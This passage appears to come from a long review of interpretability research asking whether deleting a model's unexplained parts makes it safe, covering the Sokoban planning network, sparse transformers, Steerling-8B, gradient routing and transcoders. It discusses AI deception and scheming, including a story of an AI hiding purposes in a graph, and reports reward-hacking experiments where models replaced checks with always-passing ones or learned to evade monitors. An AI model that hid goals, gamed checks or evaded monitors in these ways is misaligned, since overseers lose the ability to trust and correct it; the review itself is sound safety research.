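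Researchers have examined the inner workings of a real network that searches. The network, called DRC, plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or planning method. It does better with extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it plans.

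Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan in the network's activations that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network walks in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it more time to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions were far more accurate when the classifiers used the network's activations than when they used the board alone. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the team could make the agent follow a different plan by changing the activations.

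Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI give the most detailed account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They examined all 96 of the network's channels, each of which holds one activation for every square of the board, and found that 59 store the plan. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets, and its weights extend them one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another can emerge. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Someone who has programmed a route-finder would recognize all of this.

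To check their labels, the team wiped the values that channels carried from one step to the next. Wiping the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent. Those 37 include 21 channels that the team could not label.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this network an agentic mesa-optimiser and present it as proof that such optimisers exist. Applying the deletion rule to it would remove the 21 unlabelled channels and keep all 59 that store the plan. The pruned network might play somewhat worse, but it would keep its planning machinery, because that is the part people understood.

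The team did learn something about the network's aim by reading it. The plan's values don't fall as a route gets longer, even though training took off 0.1 points for every step. The network tends to pick shorter routes only because these usually connect a box to a target first, and the team used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They describe the mismatch between the reward and the learned values as benign, but they could judge this only because they already knew what a good Sokoban player does. The network's channels show where it plans to push the boxes, and people have to decide whether the boxes should go there. Sokoban also has no overseer to deceive, so it can't show whether people could spot a deceptive scheme in a planner they can read.

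Planning in language models looks less orderly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that one family of models has piecemeal planning abilities and does not use the same circuit for every planning task. In a typical successful case, some features represent a word that the model will write later, and these activate other features that help the text lead up to it. Researchers can find such a circuit by starting from the word and tracing backwards. But a hidden goal might influence many answers without producing a single word to start from. The paper suggests starting instead from a broader action, such as a refusal, and finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to it.

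Someone could read a model's plan perfectly and still not know its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that researchers trained to read ten moves at a time from the activations of a language model crossing a grid. The activations came from just before the model began to reason and just before its first move, and the training targets were the moves it went on to make. In the maze where every door is red, a decoder like this could predict every step the agent takes without revealing whether the agent's goal is to reach doors or red things.

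### Why reading the outputs is not enough

Developers would presumably test a pruned model before using it and read its output, including any written reasoning. This might reveal problems that arise when its parts combine in unexpected ways. Nanda gives the usual reason for trusting a model's internals more than its output: a sophisticated deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its own internal processes seems much harder.

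For example, the operators in the lab story receive a dozen small requests and then, one day, a long one. Nothing about these messages looks wrong, and the reason for their timing is found only in the graph.

One commenter on Nanda's post worried that asking a model about its hidden goals works well in academic experiments because nobody has trained those models very hard to appear friendly. Developers train commercial chatbots much harder to appear friendly, so a chatbot's internals may be a better guide to its goals than what it says.

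Nanda once thought this advantage made interpretability the way to get highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. Evidence from internals is incomplete, because superposition makes features hard to separate and even the best tools leave errors. Outputs can also reveal more than the argument suggests, because a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps, which gives it a reason to put important information where people can read it. Internals are therefore better evidence than outputs when researchers can read them well, but a poor reading of the activations may be less informative than a careful reading of the text.

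### Deletion supplies no good aims

Deleting parts of a model can also achieve only so much. If a chess program has learned to imitate human games, removing the parts behind its worst moves might make it as good as the stronger players in its training data. But it would be very unlikely to make the program play like Stockfish, a chess engine far better than any person, because nothing in the program computes moves of that quality. Deletion may well be limited in the same way when the goal is to improve the moral quality of an AI's decisions.

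The gains are also likely to shrink with each deletion. Suppose five faults in a model cause bad decisions in 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 of every hundred cases. Researchers who start with the worst fault will prevent 16 bad decisions with the first deletion but only one with the fifth, perhaps for just as much work. Real faults might not follow such a regular pattern. Shrinking gains are mainly a problem for people who remove known faults one by one. Someone who deletes everything unexplained does it all at once, but still can't give the model better aims than the remaining parts already contain.

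Understanding a model's parts doesn't give it good aims. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people who know which circuits make a model refuse a request can audit and change its refusals, but can't work out from those circuits what the model should value. Developers have to decide that and then train the model to value it. If training has already given the understood parts decent aims, removing hidden competing aims might be enough. But the AI in the lab story lacked a strong wish to be honest, and no deletion could have given it one.

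### Why understood parts still help

Defenders of the proposal can accept nearly all of this. They can concede that a model made of understood parts may still be unsafe, but argue that it will be far easier for people to check.

The Sokoban network offers some support. Earlier researchers used classifiers to choose which activations to change, and they succeeded in redirecting the agent's own movements 20.7 percent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels they had identified and succeeded 53.2 percent of the time. For pushing boxes, the improvement was smaller, from 82.5 to 86.3 percent. Their account of the parts also let them predict something about the whole. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The team reasoned that strengthening the weights that extend routes would keep longer routes stable. They multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the network solved a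 40 by 40 level.

The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue allowed for this kind of help. Greenblatt thought that finding strong evidence of scheming could be much easier than ruling it out, because people who understood a model's internals might be able to construct situations in which a scheming model would try to take over. They would not have to check hundreds of billions of combinations, because one that led to a harmful act would be enough to stop a release. In a model without unexplained parts, they could also follow every step that led to the act. The summary of Rob Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda makes the similarly modest claim that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help if other methods fill the gaps.

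Easier checking depends on what the inspectors look at. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that studies the 1,000 features most closely related to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team would miss any deception that uses features with harmless descriptions. Barez and colleagues also note that researchers have hardly tested the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. In the lab story, the feature to worry about would probably have a label like "graph search", and an inspector would have to look at what the AI had put into the graph.

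## The case for training models so that little is left unexplained

The arguments so far are about finished models. One commenter in the 2020 thread about *Zoom In* wanted to use the readable 95 percent of a network during training to keep the network from becoming deceptive, in which case there may be nothing hidden to delete.

The timing matters because a model has no reason to conceal anything until it is deceptive. Before the robot on the grid starts going to corner A for show, it has to develop the aim of reaching B and some idea of what training rewards. It isn't hiding either of them yet, so even a partial view of the network might let developers notice and change course. But if large computations often become unreadable by accident, as another commenter suspected, the first signs could fall in the 5 percent that nobody can read.

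That is a reason to make the unreadable part smaller, which developers can do during training too. A network that never learned to store its features in superposition would also be easier to prune cleanly.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. Their one change to the training was to set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. They allowed many nonzero weights at first and tightened the limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough.

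According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), spreading one concept over many neurons is harder when each neuron has few connections. A neuron in the paper's models connects to a few dozen others, while a neuron in an ordinary, dense network connects to thousands.

The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different commands to add to them. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

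1. They put an on-off switch on every node. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. They trained only the switches, turning off as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of 86 percent would have about that loss.
3. They froze each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text.

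The resulting circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same training loss. When the team ablated only the circuit, the model did badly at the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron fires on any opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The model then writes the matching mark.

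A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Because the average falls as the text gets longer, the team predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause an error. Both predictions held, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the team understood the circuit, because they used its mechanism to predict how the model would behave on new inputs.

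Most of each model is still unexplained, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted. The team studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Deleting everything outside the explained circuits would leave a program that can match quotation marks, count brackets and do very little else.

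### What sparse weights cost

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found they could improve both by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. But they estimate that sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, to train and to run.

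Hardware is part of the reason. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units combined perform about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but the team thinks networks with scattered zeros can never be as efficient as dense ones. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, and hope instead to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

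They have also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even GPT-2 small has more than that. Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey.

One way around this drawback is to keep a dense model and train a sparse one beside it. At each layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back again. Training leaves the finished dense model unchanged and adjusts the sparse model and the bridges so that a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same result as in the dense model alone. In one test, researchers gave a dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to its value for a single mark and carried the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much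 more likely to write a single mark. A second test, about whether a line should end in a colon, worked less well.

Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged model for one narrow but important subject, such as deception, because explaining a whole frontier model would take too many resources. A bridged model could also be a candidate for the readable program that replaces the original. But the bridges don't translate perfectly between the two models, and whatever they miss remains unexplained.

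### Describing one weight at a time

People chose all 20 tasks, and a dangerous mechanism may belong to a task that nobody thought to include. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by starting from single weights. Their program sets one weight to zero, runs the model on a body of text and records where its predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One guess that worked was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

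The program tests a guessed function by zeroing the weight everywhere except where the function predicts that it matters. If zeroing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010 and this partial zeroing raises it by only 0.0001, the function has recovered 90 percent of the weight's effect. The program also tries the reverse, keeping the weight only where the function predicts that it doesn't matter. If that recovers 20 percent, the function's score is the lower of 90 and 100 − 20, which is 80. To pass, a function must score at least 75 and apply to no more than half of the text, because a function that is true everywhere would recover the weight's full effect without explaining when the weight matters.

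The strictest version repeats the test on ten samples of text that the language model was never shown, and a weight passes only if its average score is reliably high. Two of the four models tested came from Drori, who has warned that circuits pruned from sparse models may be readable but unfaithful to what the model actually computes. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
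|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no description that passes the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zeros need no explanation, so most weights in the sparse models can count as explained. In a model with 99 percent zeros, the explained share would be 99.15 percent, close to the 99.9 percent that some defenders of deletion hope for. But the other 0.85 percent would include most of the nonzero weights, and deleting it would presumably wreck the model.

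The pass rates are probably too low, because the functions can use only nearby words. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best function scored −0.98 when given only the current token (a word or piece of a word), and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight tokens. A weight that responded to any mention of a person would probably fail, even if its role were simple. Even a weight that passes is not fully explained, since the function describes when the weight matters but not what it does.

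### Letting only a few neurons fire

Developers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons fire at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has a block of 8,192 neurons, and only the eight strongest can fire at once. To test whether the neurons had clear meanings, the team had a language model describe 100 of them and then use each description to predict which new passages would make the neuron fire. The predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing.

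In a sentence about Jack being hungry and looking for something to eat, the model predicts "eat" from the preceding words with a probability of 98 percent. With all the other neurons in these blocks switched off, 11 neurons reproduced 95 percent of that probability. Switching off only those 11 left about 20 percent of it, so other neurons can partly produce the prediction without them.

This kind of sparsity seems to require far fewer resources. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 doesn't worsen a model's predictions if its layers are about 2.3 times as wide. The estimate comes from 35 very small models, so it may not hold for large ones.

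### Passing every answer through named concepts

After sparse training, people still have to work out what each neuron means. The company Guide Labs chose many of the meanings in advance for its model Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. It is the largest public language model designed to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the company built it. An automated system drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens of training text. During training, the model learned to detect these concepts and to use them in its predictions. Just before it chooses a word, it splits its activation into three parts:

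h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, and u is a weighted sum of about 100,000 more that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is what the other two miss. The equation resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but this model is trained with the split in place. The next step is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. If they contribute 5, 3 and 1, the named and learned concepts together account for 8/9 of the score.

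Training keeps the residual small in three ways. It penalizes the model for detecting the wrong concepts, teaches u to reproduce what the named concepts leave out, and randomly zeroes the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the concepts supply over 84 percent of the contribution to each token on average. The company also removed the residual altogether and found "only a small effect" on several standard benchmarks. This test applied the simplest form of the deletion proposal to a model whose training had prepared it for the deletion. Because zeros often appeared in the residual during training, removing the residual should also cause less spoofing than it would in an ordinary model.

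But removing the residual doesn't remove everything that people have not named, because the discovered concepts remain. These learned to absorb whatever the named concepts missed, which helps explain why the residual is expendable. A stricter test would also delete any discovered concepts that nobody can label, but the announcement doesn't include one.

The concepts are also only at the end of the network. Everything before them is a transformer as hard to interpret as any other, and a plan could form there. Someone watching the concepts would see only the plan's effect on the words the model was about to write.

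A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises another worry, that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts don't cause its decisions. The design partly addresses this, since changing a concept's strength does change the scores of words. It is less clear that each concept carries only what its label describes. Training the model to predict text can add other information to a concept's strength, a problem Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. To limit it, they replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels early in training, then did so less and less often.

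Knowing the concepts may not be enough to fix a model's mistakes, either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested ways to correct errors in Steerling-8B and a conventional model. For Steerling, it replaced the model's concept estimates with chosen values. The paper concludes that such methods can't correct a model's errors, even when its internal representations are nearly perfect.

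The approach is at least practical. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of computation, Madsen and colleagues found that the concepts imposed a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Making the weights sparse imposes a far larger penalty, although it also explains much more of the computation.

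### Choosing where a model stores what it learns

Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. For each training example, the training process computes a gradient, which is a list of how to adjust every weight so that the model does better on that example. Gradient routing cancels parts of the list so that chosen examples change only one region of the network, which developers delete when training ends. The method isn't meant to make the network readable. In one of their tests, Cloud and colleagues used a small agent on a 5 by 5 grid.

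Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version for language models. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for a subject they want to remove, and sort the training text into three groups:

- Text that clearly belongs to the subject changes only the reserved region.
- Some text that clearly doesn't belong to it passes through the model with the reserved region switched off, so the rest learns to work alone.
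- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

The team trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology this way. At any given level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on text with the biology articles filtered out. General learning was about 6 percent slower. A model treated this way relearns the subject more slowly than one that had its knowledge of the subject suppressed after training.

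The main advantage of routing over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, the team tried to remove Spanish while leaving some of the Spanish text unlabelled. Even a little unlabelled Spanish text taught the language to a model trained on filtered data. With routing, the unlabelled text still mostly changed the reserved region, apparently because that region already contained the relevant knowledge. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

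This deletion is almost the reverse of the original proposal. Developers know what went into the region because they chose it, though they may not understand how the weights inside it work. The method is therefore a blocklist, so someone has to recognise at least some examples of what they want to remove.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used gradient routing against reward hacking, a kind of misalignment in which a model earns a high score in training in a way the developers did not intend. Developers often use a monitor to detect reward hacking and lower the score, but monitors miss some cases, and the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. In one toy example, the model is asked for the color of a banana and accidentally gets extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor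 catches "actually" but not "indeed". When every detected case was penalized, the model learned to use "indeed" all the time.

One method uses a monitor to decide which parts of a model each answer trains. Researchers add two sets of new neurons to a trained model and freeze the old weights. An answer that the monitor flags changes only the first set, while other answers change both. Flagging doesn't affect the reward, so this training doesn't teach the model to hide from the monitor. The second set also trains by itself on tasks where cheating is impossible or where the monitor does apply a penalty. The researchers then delete the first set.

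The largest of these experiments used a model with 8 billion weights. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return its solution with a program that checked it. The monitor could detect only one of three ways to cheat, which was replacing the check with one that always passes. When the team penalised this, the model stopped doing it but removed one of the rules from the check in about 26 percent of its answers. With routing, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38 percent of answers before the deletion and almost never cheated afterwards. The share of problems it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

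The team also tried a version on a model with 32 billion weights that learned from recorded coding sessions, many of which contained cheating. The labels identified only a fifth of the sessions with cheating. When the team told the model to cheat, it never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated about 30 percent of the time. Without that instruction, most methods did about equally well. The team trained one model per method and tested each on 99 tasks, so smaller differences are uncertain.

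These results suggest that a deletion can remove bad behaviour beyond the examples people recognise. But Ward and colleagues note that undetected cheating can survive if it has too little in common with the detected kind. The region can also absorb useful skills, which are then deleted with it, and routing often left the model worse at its task than a penalty did. Deletion would also miss a hidden aim that never led to a flagged answer, because nothing would route that aim to the region.

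### Not fighting gradient descent

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from an interpretability company, comes closest to the 2020 suggestion. Goodfire wants to see what a model will learn from each training example and choose which of those lessons the model keeps. The essay describes a model that trains on correct arithmetic written in pirate slang, and so gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used an SAE to split the example's effect into features, and found both lessons, along with accidental ones such as starting sentences with "So".

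According to Goodfire, removing the pirate direction from every update eventually fails, because training on the text still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. The company therefore tries not to work against gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Gradient routing, which Goodfire names as an inspiration, follows this principle by letting the model learn the unwanted behaviour in a place where developers can remove it. By the same argument, deleting part of a model and then continuing to train on the same data is risky, because the pressure that produced the deleted part would still be there.

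A general objection to using interpretability in training is that a model may learn to satisfy the tool without changing the behaviour the tool is supposed to detect. Goodfire agrees that simple versions of this training have that problem. In its work on hallucinations, it rewarded a model using a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, and ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model so that the model in training couldn't change the activations the probe read. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the model could in principle learn to write text that causes the probe to miss hallucinations when it runs on the frozen copy. Also, a model that makes things up is not necessarily trying to hide anything.

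Goodfire also suggests training with one set of tools and inspecting the result with another. Tools that take little compute to run, such as SAEs, could guide training, while slower and more thorough ones would examine the model before release. Goodfire concedes that this is untested and that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together.

Another difficulty, perhaps the most challenging according to the essay, is following a model through training. A component's meaning can drift as the model learns, and an interpretability tool that works at one stage may give wrong results at the next.

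## What a model loses when the unexplained parts are removed

Steerling-8B lost little when Guide Labs removed its unexplained residual, but the company had trained it to work without one. Ordinary models are not trained for this. The first person to reply in the 2020 thread asked how much performance a network would lose without its unexplained 5 percent, and researchers now have partial answers for several language models.

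### The 99 percent argument

In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt argued that people might explain 90 percent of a large model's performance and still learn almost nothing about whether it is safe. Greenblatt put the threshold at about 99 percent.

Most of text prediction is easy. Small models already handle spelling, grammar and common phrases. One of the sceptics observed that GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4 on a scale of prediction performance that starts from a mean-ablated model. Whatever makes GPT-4 more useful or more dangerous than GPT-2 therefore falls within the small part of the scale that remains.

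Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 would need to reproduce at least 98 percent of the model's performance on web text to predict text better than GPT-3.5. Zero percent on this scale means guessing from the frequencies of single words or word pairs. Greenblatt added "I should double check my numbers", so the 98 percent is a rough guess. If it is about right, an explanation that reached 90 percent might cover only abilities that nobody worried about, and readers could not tell from the percentage alone whether it covered any of what was new in GPT-4.

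Greenblatt had auditing in mind, where the fear is that the unexplained 2 percent contains something bad. Deleting that 2 percent would remove whatever is there, but also the improvement from one generation of models to the next. Developers who cut GPT-4 down to the level of GPT-3.5 could have used GPT-3.5 instead. The cut-down model would be worth making only if people could trust it much more than an ordinary model of the same ability.

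Nanda found the point compelling but doubted that anyone needs 99 percent, partly because of the view, described earlier, that two generations differ in a few crucial places. Nanda recalled a study of much smaller models in which the larger ones stood out more by predicting additional tokens almost perfectly than by being slightly better at everything. But someone planning a deletion would need the explained part to include those crucial places. Otherwise, a loss of 2 percent could remove nearly everything that made the new model better.

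One way to find out is to test the explanation on tasks where the newer model is far ahead. Greenblatt's example was a set of interview-style programming problems, of which GPT-4 might solve 50 percent and GPT-3.5 only 20 percent. An explanation that solved 40 percent would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacked. Greenblatt expected reaching 40 percent to be about as hard as reaching 98 percent on web text, because so many parts of a model contribute to writing a program.

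Nanda also objected that ablation itself does damage. If models are "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in odd ways, removing one of them will disturb others. Two attention heads may partly cancel each other, or a mean ablation may change how the next layer's input is scaled. Some of the lost performance would then be spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense, and would not mean that the explanation had left out an important algorithm. A sceptic replied that the explanation might just be wrong. Nanda agreed that a genuinely different algorithm in an unexplained half would be very bad. The sceptical side was open in theory to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation. This might avoid the damage from ablation, but the rest of the model could also relearn whatever the explanation had left out.

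### Why "loss recovered" flatters an explanation

Researchers often report how much performance survives as "loss recovered". It has the same form as the faithfulness score, with the loss as the measure:

loss recovered = (loss of ablated model − loss after deletion) ÷ (loss of ablated model − loss of full model)

Suppose a hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0 nats. Wiping its activations raises the loss by 5.0, to 7.0, while deleting only the unexplained parts raises it by 0.1, to 2.1. The score is the share of the 5.0-nat increase that the second method avoids, which is 4.9 ÷ 5.0, or 98 percent.

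The same deletion looks much worse when measured in training compute. As developers spend more compute on training, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve towards a floor, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose the curve for this family of models is

loss = 1.7 + k × C^(−0.15)

where C is the compute and k is a constant. The full model is 0.3 nats above the floor and the cut model is 0.4 above it. Dividing one by the other removes k, and the ratio of compute is (0.4 ÷ 0.3)^(1 ÷ 0.15), or about 7. The cut model therefore predicts text about as well as a model trained with a seventh of the compute.

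The table applies the same calculation to other scores.

| Loss recovered | Loss after deletion | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 0.14% |
| 98% | 2.1 | 15% |
| 99% | 2.05 | 36% |
| 99.9% | 2.005 | 90% |

An explanation that scores 90 percent loses nearly all the improvement from the last few generations of training. The score also depends on how badly the baseline model performs. If wiping the activations had raised the loss to 12.0, the same cut model would score 99 percent, though its predictions would be no better.

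The compute figure shows how far back a deletion sets a model, but it has weaknesses too. Researchers have to estimate the curve, and an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.15 would reduce the ratio from 7 to about 2.6. The figure is also still based on an average over ordinary text, which can miss rare behaviours.

### One layer of GPT-4

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report both measures for GPT-4. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the model's activations at one layer, about five-sixths of the way through the network, and passed only the reconstruction on to the next layer. Loss recovered was 98.2 percent, with zero ablation as the baseline, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

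This was the simplest form of deletion. It was done at a single layer and kept even the features that nobody could label. The team thought many of GPT-4's features still mixed several meanings.

Researchers tried something close to the stricter form of deletion on GPT-2 small. A program described each feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by short word patterns with gaps in them. The researchers then estimated how strong each feature should be from its patterns alone, rebuilt the activation at layer 8 from these estimates, and ran the rest of the model. In the best case, the result predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token. That is a very low bar, and most of what the SAE had preserved was lost. Word patterns are a crude way to describe a feature, so better descriptions would presumably preserve more, but the experiment shows that identifying a model's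 features can still leave much of what they do unexplained.

Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries, meaning more features in total, to reach the same error when the team held the number of active features constant. Giving the SAE more compute reduced the error, which seemed to level off at around 9 percent. The team wasn't sure why, but suggested that the activations may contain structure or noise that a sparse dictionary can't capture.

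### Replacing many layers at once

Deleting the remainder throughout a model means replacing many layers, and errors at one layer feed into the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and predicts the block's output using a limited number of features. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later blocks.

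The team replaced every block of neurons in an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder that had 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. To leave out obvious continuations, the team used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But according to the 99 percent argument, the value of a good model lies roughly in these less obvious cases.

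The transcoder's average error was about 11.5 percent per layer, with 88 features active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the team used 30 million features. An average of 235 were active, and the error was 21.7 percent.

The replacement model kept its original attention heads, and the team's method does not explain why a head attends to particular tokens. In one example, Haiku picks 1945 in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The team's graph shows features that mark an option as the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. Deleting everything unexplained would remove this step too.

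Other researchers have since confirmed that matching each layer is much easier than replacing the whole model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests transcoders against a simpler alternative that keeps only some of the model's own neurons and adds small learned corrections. Transcoders imitated each layer's output about as well. With all the replacements in place, however, the transcoder model's predictions strayed substantially further from the original's than those of any neuron-based version. The researchers trained the corrections partly on this measure, which may explain some of the difference.

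Something similar happens in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but its accuracy fell when they replaced every layer for every patch of the image. The early layers, which process the patches, were hard to replace.

When Ameisen and colleagues study how a model handles a particular prompt, they avoid these problems by adding the errors back as fixed numbers. They then draw a graph of how features and errors influence the answer, and score it in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the answer through features alone. The completeness score, which allows partial credit, is the share of the input to the graph's important points that comes from features. One example graph scored 0.80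 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A gap like this can arise because the shares multiply across steps. If features supplied 85 percent of the input at each of three steps in a row, only 61 percent of the influence would pass through features all the way. With ordinary transcoders, which write to one layer each, the same example scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement.

Adding the errors back makes the answers match on that prompt, but the two models still respond differently when their features are changed. The team changed a feature in both and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The mismatch grew with every layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged far more than their directions. Larger dictionaries made the mismatch slightly worse. The graphs were still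 a fair guide to which features matter, since their predictions of how one feature would affect another had a correlation of 0.72 with the real effects. But anyone who used the replacement model instead of the original would depend on it to respond properly to inputs that nobody had checked.

### What the error contains

If the error were mostly noise, dropping it would be sensible, and the losses above would come from the clumsiness Nanda described. Engels and colleagues, who found that about half of the error is linearly predictable, also examined how the error changes as SAEs get larger. They used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

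Large SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones. The part of the error that a linear function could predict shrank as the SAEs grew, which suggests that it contains features the smaller SAEs had not learned. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same size when the number of active features was held constant. A new SAE trained only on the predictable part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained. One trained only on the rest left 59 percent unexplained, and its features were slightly harder to interpret.

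Putting each part of the error back separately repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. This included the part that larger dictionaries may never absorb, so deleting it would make the predictions worse.

It is less clear that this part belongs to the model. Some of it depends on the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE may be creating it. If so, restoring it helps mainly by returning the activation to a state that the later layers normally receive. Engels and colleagues describe a related dispute. An earlier researcher found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors were especially harmful. When others used random changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations, the gap disappeared. A model may simply be more sensitive to changes that resemble real information.

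A small overall error can also hide a large error in part of the activations. In some models, a single direction has such large values that it accounts for nearly all of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance, almost entirely by reconstructing this one direction. They missed 33 percent of the variance in all other directions, which the paper calls the content. Across the models in the study, standard SAEs left 12 to 33 percent of the content unexplained when 64 features could be active.

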